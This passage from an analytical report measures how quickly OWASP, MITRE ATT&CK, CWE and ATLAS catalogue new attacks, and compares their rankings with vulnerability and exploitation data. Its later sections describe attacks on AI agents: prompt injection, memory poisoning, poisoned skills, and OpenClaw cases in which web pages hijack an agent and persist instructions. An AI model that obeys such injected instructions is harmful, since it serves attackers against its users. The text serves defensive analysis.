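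The survey has also kept poor logging and monitoring on the list since 2017. Poor logging is a missing defence that makes attacks harder to notice, not an attack itself, so its inclusion can't be early or late in the same sense. OWASP expects test data to always underrepresent poor logging.

The attacks that the survey added all seem to belong on the list, but they had all caused serious harm before they were listed. The survey is better described as a correction for gaps and poor weighting in the test data than as an early warning.

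In 2017, 516 people each ranked up to four candidates for the OWASP list. Exposure of private information came first with 748 points and cryptographic failures second with 584, but OWASP decided that both fitted an existing class. It added deserialisation, which came third, and logging, which came fifth. OWASP (2017) said it could "safely claim consensus" on the two additions, but the outcome also depended on how its editors had defined the other classes.

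Specialists also help write the entries. According to Trend Micro's *Overview OWASP Top 10 2021* (2021), Frohoff and Lawrence helped write the one on deserialisation, and Orange Tsai, a researcher known for finding SSRF flaws, wrote the one on SSRF. Their knowledge is valuable, but their involvement also ties the list to what interests researchers. OWASP acknowledged in 2007 that its use of vulnerability data biased the list towards security researchers' discoveries.

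OWASP has had less success when a small group chose without a survey. In 2004 it added denial of service (making a site unavailable) based on its own research, then dropped it in 2007, when it ranked 17th in MITRE's data. In the first draft of the 2017 list, OWASP (2017) proposed classes for insufficient attack detection and prevention and for underprotected APIs, which programs use to exchange data. The draft drew so much criticism that OWASP (2017) appealed for an end to infighting and arranged working sessions at the London summit. Participants there agreed to reserve up to two places for forward-looking classes, and the survey followed in August.

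OWASP kept neither of the draft's proposals under its original name, but that does not mean they were wrong. The logging class partly overlaps with attack detection, and OWASP published a separate Top 10 for APIs in 2019.

### ATT&CK's shorter cycle

Harris (2025) notes in *MITRE Reveals "Detection Overhaul" In ATT&CK v18* that ATT&CK draws on real-world observations of attackers. MITRE therefore does not have to wait until testers can measure how many applications have a flaw. ATT&CK is also not limited to ten entries, so MITRE can add a technique without removing another.

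MITRE publishes major versions of its list of attack techniques about twice a year. Version 18 came out in October 2025, version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October 2026, with a smaller update in August. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for attacks on company networks, and its *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 and 479. The October version also added techniques that target or use AI.

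ATT&CK records campaigns, which are particular operations by attackers, as well as techniques. Campaign entries cite dated reports, so it is possible to measure how long MITRE took to add each one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns* lists the four that MITRE added in April. The table also includes the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, which MITRE added in October. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) dates the first report of the breach to 24 February.

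| Campaign | When it took place | Earliest fully dated report | Added to ATT&CK | Months from report to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Operation AkaiRyū (espionage in Japan and Europe) | June–September 2024 | 26 November 2024 | April 2026 | 17 |
| Operation Digital Eye (espionage in southern Europe) | June–July 2024 | 10 December 2024 | April 2026 | 17 |
| Espionage using Claude Code agents | September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | April 2026 | 5 |
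| Attacks on Polish energy sites | December 2025 | 30 January 2026 | April 2026 | 3 |
| Breach of Mexican government systems | December 2025–February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | October 2026 | 8 |

Fixed release dates also delay additions to ATT&CK, but by months rather than the years that OWASP's cycle takes. The full technical report on the Mexican breach came out on 10 April, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026). ATT&CK's April version came out 18 days later without the campaign, which was added in the next major version six months after that.

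The two 17-month cases need another explanation. The citation for Operation Digital Eye shows that someone had retrieved the report by 27 February 2025, but the October 2025 version did not include an entry for the campaign. MITRE apparently had the evidence and took more than a year to publish the entry, perhaps because it gave priority to other work.

These lags are not directly comparable with those for the web list. A campaign entry may consist entirely of techniques that ATT&CK already had, so adding one is easier than creating a new class. The ATT&CK lags here are also measured from when someone reports a real attack, while the web list's are measured from when someone first describes the attack, perhaps years before anybody uses it. Measured from the disclosure of the Capital One breach, SSRF took 26 months to enter the web list, against 3 to 17 months for the five campaigns to enter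 ATT&CK. ATT&CK was still faster, but the difference is much smaller than with the nine-year lag.

How quickly a catalogue of observed behaviour adds an attack also depends on somebody noticing an intrusion and publishing a usable report, and investigators may have good reasons to wait. Gambit Security, the company that reported the Mexican breach, held back its full report to give the affected organisations more time to respond. Such a catalogue also leaves out attacks that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not yet used. A list like OWASP's could in principle include these earlier, as it did with CSRF.

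A list of techniques may leave out what made an attack dangerous, even when the attack is well documented. *Attack navigator*, an analysis by Claude's maker, Anthropic, discusses the 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code agents. Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100. The attackers used about as many ATT&CK techniques as medium-risk attackers do, so a defender who judged them by that number would have underestimated them. The campaign stood out for the software around the model, which let an AI agent chain the stages of the attack together.

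## What vulnerability databases show about earlier rankings

A list can add an attack promptly and still rank it too high or too low. One way to check a ranking is to compare it with vulnerability databases, which record the flaws people report, and with the much smaller number that attackers have exploited. MITRE's CWE Top 25 suits this check because MITRE computes it from such data with a published formula. The latest edition includes most of the weaknesses that attackers exploit, but its order bears little relation to how often they exploit them.

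### How MITRE computes the Top 25

The Top 25 is a yearly ranking of what MITRE calls the "most dangerous" software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) starts from 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each record may carry one or more CWE labels from the organisation that published it or from other analysts. MITRE counts the records for each weakness and averages their scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. It then rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

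**frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) ÷ (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)**

**severity = (average CVSS for this weakness − lowest CVSS) ÷ (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)**

**score = frequency × severity × 100**

The example below has three invented weaknesses, in a dataset where CVSS scores run from 2 to 10.

| Invented figures | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
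|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakness A | 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| Weakness B | 100 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 8.2 |
| Weakness C | 10 | 9.6 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.0 |

Weakness B is far more severe than A but would need 560 records to match A's score. Weakness C is the most severe of the three but scores zero, because the rarest weakness always gets a frequency of zero.

Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), most of them at NIST, criticised the formula for this. Their paper, also available as *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021), describes the equation as a form of the common risk matrix, which combines probability with severity. When the equation multiplies counts by average severity, the counts decide most of the order, because they can differ a hundredfold between weaknesses while average severities are usually much closer together. The same four researchers repeated the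 point in *A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021), writing that the equation "highly biases frequency and almost ignores exploitability and impact".

Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of each count twice before rescaling it, which shrinks the gap between common and rare weaknesses. In the invented example, this change alone raises B's frequency from 0.09 to 0.63 and its score to about 57, ahead of A's.

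MITRE did not adopt the change. The methods published in MITRE (2022) and MITRE (2024) use the original formula, as does the 2025 edition. MITRE argues that a weakness developers rarely introduce does not belong on the list, however bad its consequences. That is sensible for someone deciding what to teach programmers, but less helpful to a security team deciding what to repair first. The list's publicity obscures this difference. The release notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), describes the entries as the most critical weaknesses that "adversaries exploit", but the formula does not measure exploitation. Measuring it would be difficult because, as MITRE (2025) points out, people who report a vulnerability do not have to say whether anyone is exploiting it.

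### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

Since 2021, CISA has published a separate catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and MITRE now also ranks the weaknesses behind its entries. According to MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026), 182 of the vulnerabilities in the Top 25's data had entered the catalogue by 15 January 2026. That is fewer than one in 200, so the Top 25 is based almost entirely on flaws that nobody is known to have attacked.

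The table's ranks come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), and its counts come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026).

| Weakness | Rank in Top 25 | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OS command injection (input runs as a system command) | 9 | 1 | 20 |
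| Use after free (a program uses memory it has released) | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds write (a program writes outside its allotted memory) | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| Insecure deserialisation | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Path traversal (input leads to a forbidden file) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Code injection | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Authentication bypass by another path | not listed | 8 | 6 |
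| Heap-based buffer overflow | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | below 10 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) | 3 | none | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | none | 0 |

The Top 25 includes nine of the ten leading exploited weaknesses, but its order matches exploitation poorly. The weaknesses in the first four places had 11 exploited vulnerabilities in total, while OS command injection, in ninth place, had 20. For the nine weaknesses on both lists, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order) is −0.03. Leaving out cross-site scripting, which is first in the Top 25 but tenth by exploitation, raises it to 0.38. Nine weaknesses are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation would be higher than either figure if the Top 25's order tracked exploitation.

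Missing authentication, which lets anyone use a powerful feature without logging in, is the exploited class most clearly ranked too low in the Top 25. It ranks 21st among reported flaws but fourth among exploited ones. Deserialisation ranks ten places lower in the Top 25 than on the exploited list. MITRE offers several explanations for such gaps, including that code scanners find some flaws easily and that attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code. If these explanations are right, scanners add many flaws that are easy to find to the database, and attackers ignore most of them.

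Seven of the 25 weaknesses had no known exploited vulnerabilities. Joe Jarzombek, a software security specialist, objected on a mailing list the day the 2025 edition came out. He asked what made those seven worth including and said he could not see why CSRF had no exploited cases (Jarzombek, 2025). CSRF attacks may have gone unnoticed. MITRE notes that part of a CSRF attack takes place outside the affected company's network and that the forged request looks legitimate, so software that watches the company's traffic may miss it.

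The KEV catalogue is therefore better evidence that attackers exploit a type of flaw than that they don't. CSRF attacks may go undetected, but the 11 cases of missing authentication are known to have happened. The catalogue also covers only flaws with CVE numbers, which are not given to flaws in a bank's custom-built website. Criminals might use SQL injection against thousands of such sites without any of the attacks appearing in the catalogue.

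The ranking of exploited weaknesses is also unstable. Cross-site scripting was 21st a year earlier and use after free was ninth. MITRE stopped at ten places because a single record can change the order below that. The 182 records also exclude older flaws that attackers began exploiting late, which are common. SecurityWeek (2026) counted 94 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 or earlier that CISA added to the catalogue in 2025, the oldest a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007.

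### Ten years of records against the OWASP list

Sane (2020), in *Is the OWASP Top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?*, tested the web list in a similar way. Sane counted how often each CWE label appeared in the NVD's vulnerability records for 2010 to 2019 and compared the result with the CWE labels in OWASP's 2017 classes. Buffer overflow was the most common label in the database, followed by cross-site scripting and improper input validation. OWASP ranked injection first and cross-site scripting seventh, and had no class for buffer overflows. Sane concluded that the list was not comprehensive enough and that one based on the counts would serve developers better.

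This conclusion does not follow from the data. The database covers all kinds of software, including operating systems and desktop programs, while OWASP writes for people who build web applications. Sane acknowledges the mismatch, but argues that an attacker can overflow a buffer in the server behind a website by sending it a long request. That is true, but the site's developer usually did not write the server software. Sane also treats it as a failing that the OWASP list omits weaknesses found in the database, but any list of ten would omit some.

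Ezenwoye and Liu (2022), in *Web Application Weakness Ontology Based on Vulnerability Data*, made the comparison fairer by isolating web applications. NVD records name the product but not what kind of software it is, so the researchers built their own table of products and types and matched the records to it. For 2011 to 2020 this gave them 13,346 vulnerabilities in web applications, with 127 different weaknesses. Only 11 of those weaknesses accounted for just over 70 percent of the records:

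| Weakness | Share of web application records, 2011–2020 |
|---|---:|
| Cross-site scripting | 27.6% |
| SQL injection | 9.9% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 7.0% |
| CSRF | 5.8% |
| Improper access control | 5.2% |
| Improper input validation | 4.5% |
| Path traversal | 3.3% |
| Buffer overflow | 2.3% |
| Unrestricted file upload | 2.0% |
| Code injection | 1.8% |
| Improper authentication | 1.0% |

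Buffer overflow, Sane's main example of a gap in the OWASP list, falls to eighth place with 2.3 percent. Most of the leading weaknesses fit clearly into a category on the 2017 list. Improper input validation does not, but the label is so broad that many flaws under it could equally be classed as injection or path traversal. CSRF is an omission by this measure, since OWASP removed it in 2017 and MITRE still ranked it third eight years later. The record of exploited vulnerabilities would support OWASP's decision, but it is a poor way to detect CSRF.

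OWASP's order also seems to match exploitation more closely than it matches vulnerability counts. Cross-site scripting is nearly three times as common as SQL injection in the web records, yet OWASP placed it six ranks below injection. In the exploited list for 2025, OS command injection, which OWASP classifies as injection, ranks first and cross-site scripting ranks tenth. This is only rough support, because the exploited list covers all software and a later period, but it suggests that OWASP was right to weigh technical impact as well as prevalence, and that a ranking based on Sane's counts would have been worse.

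### Old weaknesses or old labels?

These rankings have changed slowly. Jarzombek names five weaknesses in the 2025 Top 25 that were also on the first list in 2009: improper input validation, OS command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and CSRF. Researchers chose the 2009 entries by consensus, without a formula. A CISA review published in August 2026 reached a similar conclusion about exploited flaws. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5 percent of KEV entries map to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, instead gives that percentage for the types of flaw that MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007. On either account, attackers still exploit many flaws that the industry has understood for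 years.

The most obvious explanation for this record is that developers keep making the same mistakes, in which case a list that hardly changes is accurate. But the record would look much the same if attacks had changed and database staff had kept filing them under existing labels.

NVD analysts normally label vulnerabilities using a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, while the full CWE list has grown to 956, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Until 2025, MITRE converted every label to the simplified set before computing the Top 25. It replaced a label outside the set with the nearest broader weakness in the set, or dropped the label if there was none. A new type of attack could therefore have its own CWE entry and thousands of records but appear in the ranking only as part of an older, broader weakness.

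In 2025, MITRE stopped converting the labels, which changed the Top 25 independently of anything attackers did. Four weaknesses that the old procedure had kept out entered the list, three of them kinds of buffer overflow. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that improper privilege management, which dropped off the list, had 219 records under the new procedure but would have had 633 under the old one. The higher count would probably have kept it on the list.

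When MITRE lifted the restriction, it mostly uncovered old flaws under more precise names. None of the four newcomers was a new attack. Three were buffer overflows, a long-standing programming error, and the fourth, improper access control, is a very general label. This is only weak evidence that old flaws persist, because analysts can choose a precise label only if CWE already has one.

A stable rank is more informative when the label is narrow. A record filed under SQL injection describes much the same mistake in 2025 as in 2009, so its high rank is good evidence that the mistake persists. Improper input validation is a broader label that could cover almost any program that trusts its input, including an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email. If a new kind of attack were filed under that label, the ranking would not distinguish it from the older ones.

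Relabelling old records would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could draw random samples from years such as 2010, 2018 and 2025, remove the original labels, and have two analysts independently classify each flaw from its description and the code that fixed it. The analysts would need the same detailed scheme for all three years, with a leftover group for flaws that fit no class. If old mistakes persist, the mix should stay much the same and the leftover group should stay small. If new attacks have been filed under old labels, the leftover group should grow, or the broad classes should split into parts that no longer resemble their earlier contents. Researchers could also check whether the standard defence for a label would have stopped each recent flaw filed under it. Parameterised queries, for example, stop nearly everything filed under SQL injection. If a label's standard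 defence fails for a growing share of its records, the label probably now covers a new kind of flaw.

MITRE has done part of this work. For the 2025 edition, it flagged 9,468 records whose labels looked too vague or possibly wrong, about a quarter of the total, and asked the 281 organisations that had published them to check. It received answers on 2,459. MITRE reports corrections and confirmations as a single figure, so the error rate remains unknown, and the exercise covered only one year. The exploited records would be the best place to start, since a small team could read all 182 in full. For some of them, as MITRE notes, the description contains too little detail to identify the weakness.

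## How long the language model lists took to include new attacks

OWASP's web list took at least two and a half years to include each of the six attacks dated earlier. By the same measure, the lists for language model applications have been faster. OWASP listed prompt injection eleven months after the attack got its name, and in 2026 MITRE added a technique for poisoned agent tools to ATLAS within five weeks of a public demonstration. But some lags are short because the lists were new, and others look short because an existing entry was broad enough to cover almost any attack.

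The table follows five attacks. Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and planting instructions in an assistant's memory came up earlier. The other two are malicious tool servers and malicious skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools, and a malicious tool server is one that an attacker runs or has tampered with. A skill is a package of instructions and code that a user downloads to teach an agent a new task, and an attacker can hide orders in it.

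Figures in brackets are lags in months. Where the first description is dated only to a year, the lag is a range whose low end assumes a description in December and whose high end assumes one in January. "Broad class only" means an older, more general entry could cover the attack.

| Attack | First described | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | CWE | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
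| Prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 (11) | December 2025 (39) | October 2023 (13) | November 2024 (26) | January 2024 (16) |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (6) | December 2025 (34) | October 2023 (8) | November 2024, in part (21) | January 2024 (11) |
| Instructions planted in memory | 2024 | August 2026, under prompt injection (20–31) | December 2025 (12–23) | September or October 2025 (9–21) | broad class only | broad class only |
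| Malicious MCP tool servers | 2025 | broad class only | December 2025, under supply chain (0–11) | February 2026 (2–13) | broad class only | broad class only |
| Poisoned agent skills | January 2026 | broad class only | broad class only | February 2026 (1) | broad class only | broad class only |

The long lags in the agentic column mean little, since that list did not exist before December 2025.

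Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and questioned the assumption that the person prompting a model is always its user. The date OWASP added this attack to its list is open to dispute. SC Media says the 2025 edition added it, which would make the lag 21 months, but the 2023 entry already described instructions planted in websites or files that a model reads.

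Most of the ATLAS dates come from the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which gives 25 October 2023 for early language model techniques such as jailbreaking. MITRE (2023) announced the update on 6 November and based it on cases from that year. In one case, a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation. ATLAS therefore had a documented case of indirect injection within nine months of the paper.

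NIST's January 2024 report covered both forms. Willison noted at the time that it gave each a section, but complained that it misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

### Why CWE was slowest

CWE took 26 months to add prompt injection, but MITRE had the submission for only the last five. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry on 21 June 2024, and it appeared on 19 November.

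The entry only partly covers indirect injection. Its description warns that outside sources may contain malicious text, but a note says that analysts might need a different label, which it does not name, when a prompt draws on third-party sources that should not have been trusted.

The advice in MITRE's entry is also weak. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with David C's argument that no filter can reliably separate instructions from data. In one example, an assistant has a secret token in its system prompt. MITRE first suggests adding a line that tells the model to refuse questions about the token, and claims that this leaves the risk "significantly mitigated". It only afterwards suggests keeping the token out of the prompt, which is the change that would protect it.

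GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed only 19 vulnerabilities under that label in early August 2026, compared with 10,775 under the general class of injection flaws. Either few prompt injection flaws receive CVE numbers or analysts file them under other labels.

Other risks have no CWE entry of their own. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matched the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 LLM list to CWE entries. Only prompt injection had an entry written for language models, and the paper also matched it to four older weaknesses. It matched excessive agency to missing authorization and missing authentication, and found no match for misinformation. An agent that deletes files because its developer gave it too much power could therefore appear in the records as an ordinary case of missing authorization.

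### What OWASP changed in each edition

| Edition | Added | No longer separate | Renamed or widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (August 2023) | all ten entries | none | none |
| 2025 (November 2024) | system prompt leakage; vector and embedding weaknesses | model theft; insecure plugin design | denial of service became unbounded consumption; overreliance became misinformation; prompt injection, poisoning and excessive agency widened |
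| 2026 (August 2026) | none | none | system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure; prompt injection, poisoning and output handling widened |

OWASP made its largest changes in the 2025 edition. It added an entry for vector and embedding weaknesses in response to the spread of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It also widened the denial-of-service entry to include attacks that run up a victim's costs.

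In 2026 OWASP kept all ten categories but changed what they cover. The hidden context exposure category extends system prompt leakage to tool descriptions, policy information and anything else the model receives but the user is not meant to see. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this hidden context, and never to rely on it alone to control access.

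Invicti reports that improper output handling, which concerns applications that use a model's output without checking it, now explicitly covers output sent to a command-line terminal and programs that automatically fetch links in a reply. Akamai, which sells security services, describes the attack surface for prompt injection as wider too. It is less clear whether the vector entry changed. SC Media describes it as covering the technology behind AI memory, while Invicti reports that its scope is unchanged.

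Excessive agency was already the eighth entry in 2023. Some summaries, including a third-party guide, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), wrongly list it as new in the 2025 edition. That edition expanded the existing entry, as dev-angelist notes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM App*.

The mistake hides the clearest case of OWASP warning about a problem before attackers exploited it. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said in the announcement of the agentic list that agents had moved "from experiments to real deployments" that year (OWASP, 2025). OWASP had warned about models with too many permissions more than two years earlier. It had some evidence, since ChatGPT had plugins in 2023 and researchers had already turned one against its users. Excessive agency is also a design mistake rather than an attack, so OWASP could describe it without knowing how attackers would exploit it. A developer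 who took the entry seriously in 2023 would have limited an agent's permissions, which still helps against most of the later attacks in the table, but could not have learned from it to monitor a skill registry.

### How MITRE sped up ATLAS

MITRE and Microsoft launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020. New releases came irregularly for several years. MITRE's update page lists releases in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, averaging about one a quarter, with a seven-month gap in 2024.

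Additions could also take months to appear after MITRE had agreed on them. In late September 2024, Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a post from a research centre within MITRE, announced new techniques for exploiting names that models make up. For example, a model might recommend a nonexistent software package, and an attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name. The ATLAS data file dates these techniques to 12 March 2025, more than five months after the announcement. RAG poisoning has the same date.

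The pace changed in the autumn of 2025, when MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add 14 entries on attacks against agents. Seven were techniques and seven were sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique). One sub-technique covers manipulating an agent's memory so that the change carries over to later sessions. Others cover discovering what tools an agent has, or using those tools to send data out. MITRE's update page lists the release under September, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates it to October. MITRE also renamed the technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

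Some published counts of ATLAS techniques include sub-techniques and others do not, so they are easy to misread. The June 2021 figures come from MITRE (2021), and the version 5.0.0 figures come from its update page. The version 5.1.0 figures come from Vectra AI's Japanese guide, *MITRE ATLAS解説*, which cites MITRE's change log.

| ATLAS version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
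| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| 5.0.0 (autumn 2025) | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 84 | 56 | 140 |

Some of this growth comes from adding older attacks, such as impersonation, which attackers used long before language models. In April 2025 MITRE added impersonation, masquerading and cloud service discovery to ATLAS, and the ATLAS data file links all three to existing ATT&CK techniques.

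Version 5.0.0 also introduced a maturity level for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The levels let MITRE add an attack before criminals adopt it without implying that they already have.

The levels also need updating. The July 2026 version listed jailbreaking as "realized" and RAG poisoning as "demonstrated". It listed extracting a system prompt as only "feasible", although OWASP had given system prompt leakage its own place in the top ten 20 months earlier. A nearly identical sub-technique, discovering a system prompt, was listed as "demonstrated".

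MITRE then moved ATLAS to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026). The project behind these changes had 16 contributing companies, and Cunningham and Dotter credited it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Zenity supplied several of the agent techniques in the first update of 2026. One of them, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to lure an AI browser into clicking a link or copying malicious code.

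### The OpenClaw investigation

MITRE's fastest work on ATLAS concerned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025. It went viral in late January 2026 and had more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by early February, according to *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026). It stored passwords and other credentials as plain text, had persistent memory and accepted skills that nobody had vetted.

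On 9 February MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases, the earliest from 25 January and the latest from 3 February.

In the 25 January case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for the user's other applications. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher could then make the agent use its skills and could gain full control of the container, the isolated environment it ran in.

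A day later, researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a registry where people share skills for the agent. The skill contained a hidden malicious prompt that let the researchers execute code on the computer of anyone who ran it. They also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE thought the case unusual because a malicious skill can do damage through its instructions to the agent, without having to break into anything.

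In the case of 1 February, clicking a link opened the attacker's page, which used cross-site request forgery (CSRF) to reach the OpenClaw program on the user's machine and change its settings. The attacker could then turn off confirmation requests, escape the container and run commands on the computer itself, all within milliseconds.

On 3 February, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed that a web page could imitate the special markers OpenClaw used to control its model. The model treated the page's text as legitimate control instructions and ran a script without approval. The script wrote the attacker's instructions into future system prompts, so the agent kept following commands from a remote server.

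MITRE had mapped all of these cases to ATLAS 15 days after the first and six days after the last. According to Vectra AI, the February release of ATLAS added two relevant techniques, Escape to Host and Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers skill registries and remotely hosted tool servers, so it applies to both of the last two attacks in the lag table. ATLAS also has a technique for tampering with tools that an agent already uses, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which mentions MCP connections by name.

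MITRE acted impressively fast, but it overstated how new the attacks were. It wrote that it had found seven techniques unique to OpenClaw, then wrote that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. Its table of "unique" techniques includes memory poisoning and changes to an agent's configuration, which had both been in ATLAS since the previous autumn. ATT&CK already listed Escape to Host. Two of the four cases also relied on familiar web flaws: a control panel open to strangers and cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

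The investigation is also poor evidence of which attacks are most likely, because researchers carried out all four of the attacks it covers. The recurring techniques reflect what those researchers chose to try, although Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, presented them as ones that adversaries rely on. The cases also leave out the malicious skills that criminals uploaded. Conscia, a security provider, reports an early count of 341 such skills and a later count of more than 800.

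MITRE listed countermeasures for most of the techniques but marked three as "still under investigation": malicious links, changes to the agent's configuration and escape to the host computer. These three were the main steps of the 1 February attack. OpenClaw users could at least install a new version that fixed the underlying flaw, which had its own CVE number.

### Comparing the lags with the web era

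We can't tell much about how fast OWASP reacts from the early entries in its LLM list. No such list existed when prompt injection was named, so the eleven months mostly measure how long it took people to start one. The same problem affects the 2003 entries in the web list and memory poisoning in the agentic list.

ATLAS and CWE give a fairer comparison because both existed before September 2022. ATLAS took 13 months to add prompt injection, eight to add indirect prompt injection, between nine and 21 to add memory poisoning and about one to add poisoned skills. These delays are far shorter than the web list's and similar to the three to 17 months that ATT&CK took to add the five campaigns discussed earlier. CWE took longer to add prompt injection than server-side request forgery (SSRF), which it listed the year after researchers named it.

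The OWASP LLM list has had few chances to add an attack described after its first edition. The best example in the table is memory poisoning, which took 20 to 31 months to appear in the prompt injection entry. The upper figure is close to the 34 months the web list took to add deserialisation after the 2015 demonstration in Java.

OWASP has updated its LLM list more often than its web list. The three LLM editions came 15 and 21 months apart, whereas the 2017 and 2021 web editions came almost four years apart. The LLM list also began as a vote, so OWASP did not have to wait for test data. Voting saves time but provides less evidence about how much each risk matters.

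Any comparison with the web also favours the newer field, because no attack on language models has been known long enough to have a nine-year lag. By December 2026, 51 months had passed since prompt injection was named. At the same age, CSRF, SSRF and supply chain attacks were all still missing from the web list. An average of the lags at that point would have included only the attacks that OWASP added quickly.

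### When a broad class hides a delay

The lag also depends on what counts as an entry. OWASP's LLM list has had a supply chain class since August 2023. If that class counts as covering poisoned skills, the list included them 29 months before the ClawdHub demonstration. But neither the LLM list nor the agentic list has an entry specifically for skills. OWASP volunteers started a separate Agentic Skills Top 10, which was still an incubator project in May 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

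It is reasonable for OWASP to stretch an old class to cover a new attack if the usual defence for that class would also stop the attack, because a developer then loses little. Hidden context exposure clearly meets this condition, since keeping passwords out of a tool description is the same precaution as keeping them out of a system prompt.

The supply chain class also covers malicious tool servers fairly well. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in September 2025 an attacker published an imitation of an MCP server for the email service Postmark, waited until it was popular and then released an update that secretly sent the attacker copies of users' emails. Ordinary supply chain advice, such as checking the publisher or reviewing updates before installing them, could have prevented the theft.

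Existing advice fits poisoned skills less well. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss a harmful instruction written in plain English, and the ClawdHub demonstration showed that download counts were also unreliable. The general advice to limit what third-party software may do still applies, and MITRE's countermeasure for unsafe skills in OpenClaw was to restrict the permissions of the agent's tools.

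Stretching the list's existing entries to cover new attacks omits the most detail for memory poisoning. OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no expiry date or record of how far to trust each item. For prompt injection in OpenClaw, MITRE recommended guardrails and limits on using tools with untrusted data. For memory poisoning, it added measures to protect the memory itself, keep logs and separate the agent's components. A developer working from the LLM list alone could easily miss these extra measures.

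## The 2026 OWASP ranking tested against incident records

OWASP ranked the 2023 and 2025 editions of its LLM list by expert judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident records. ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, quotes Steve Wilson as saying the project had never before had "enough data for it to really weigh into the decision making".

Lambros and Wilson found that the practitioners' vote agrees only weakly with the incident records, and possibly no better than chance. The best-known gap is over prompt injection, which voters ranked first but which ranks twelfth in the records. OWASP attributes this gap to good defences. That may be right, but the study has no data on defences, and most of the events it counts as incidents are not attacks.

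### How OWASP combined the vote and the records

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and gave 6,639 of them a usable label. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from three vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV, which covers open-source software. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI, such as deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms.

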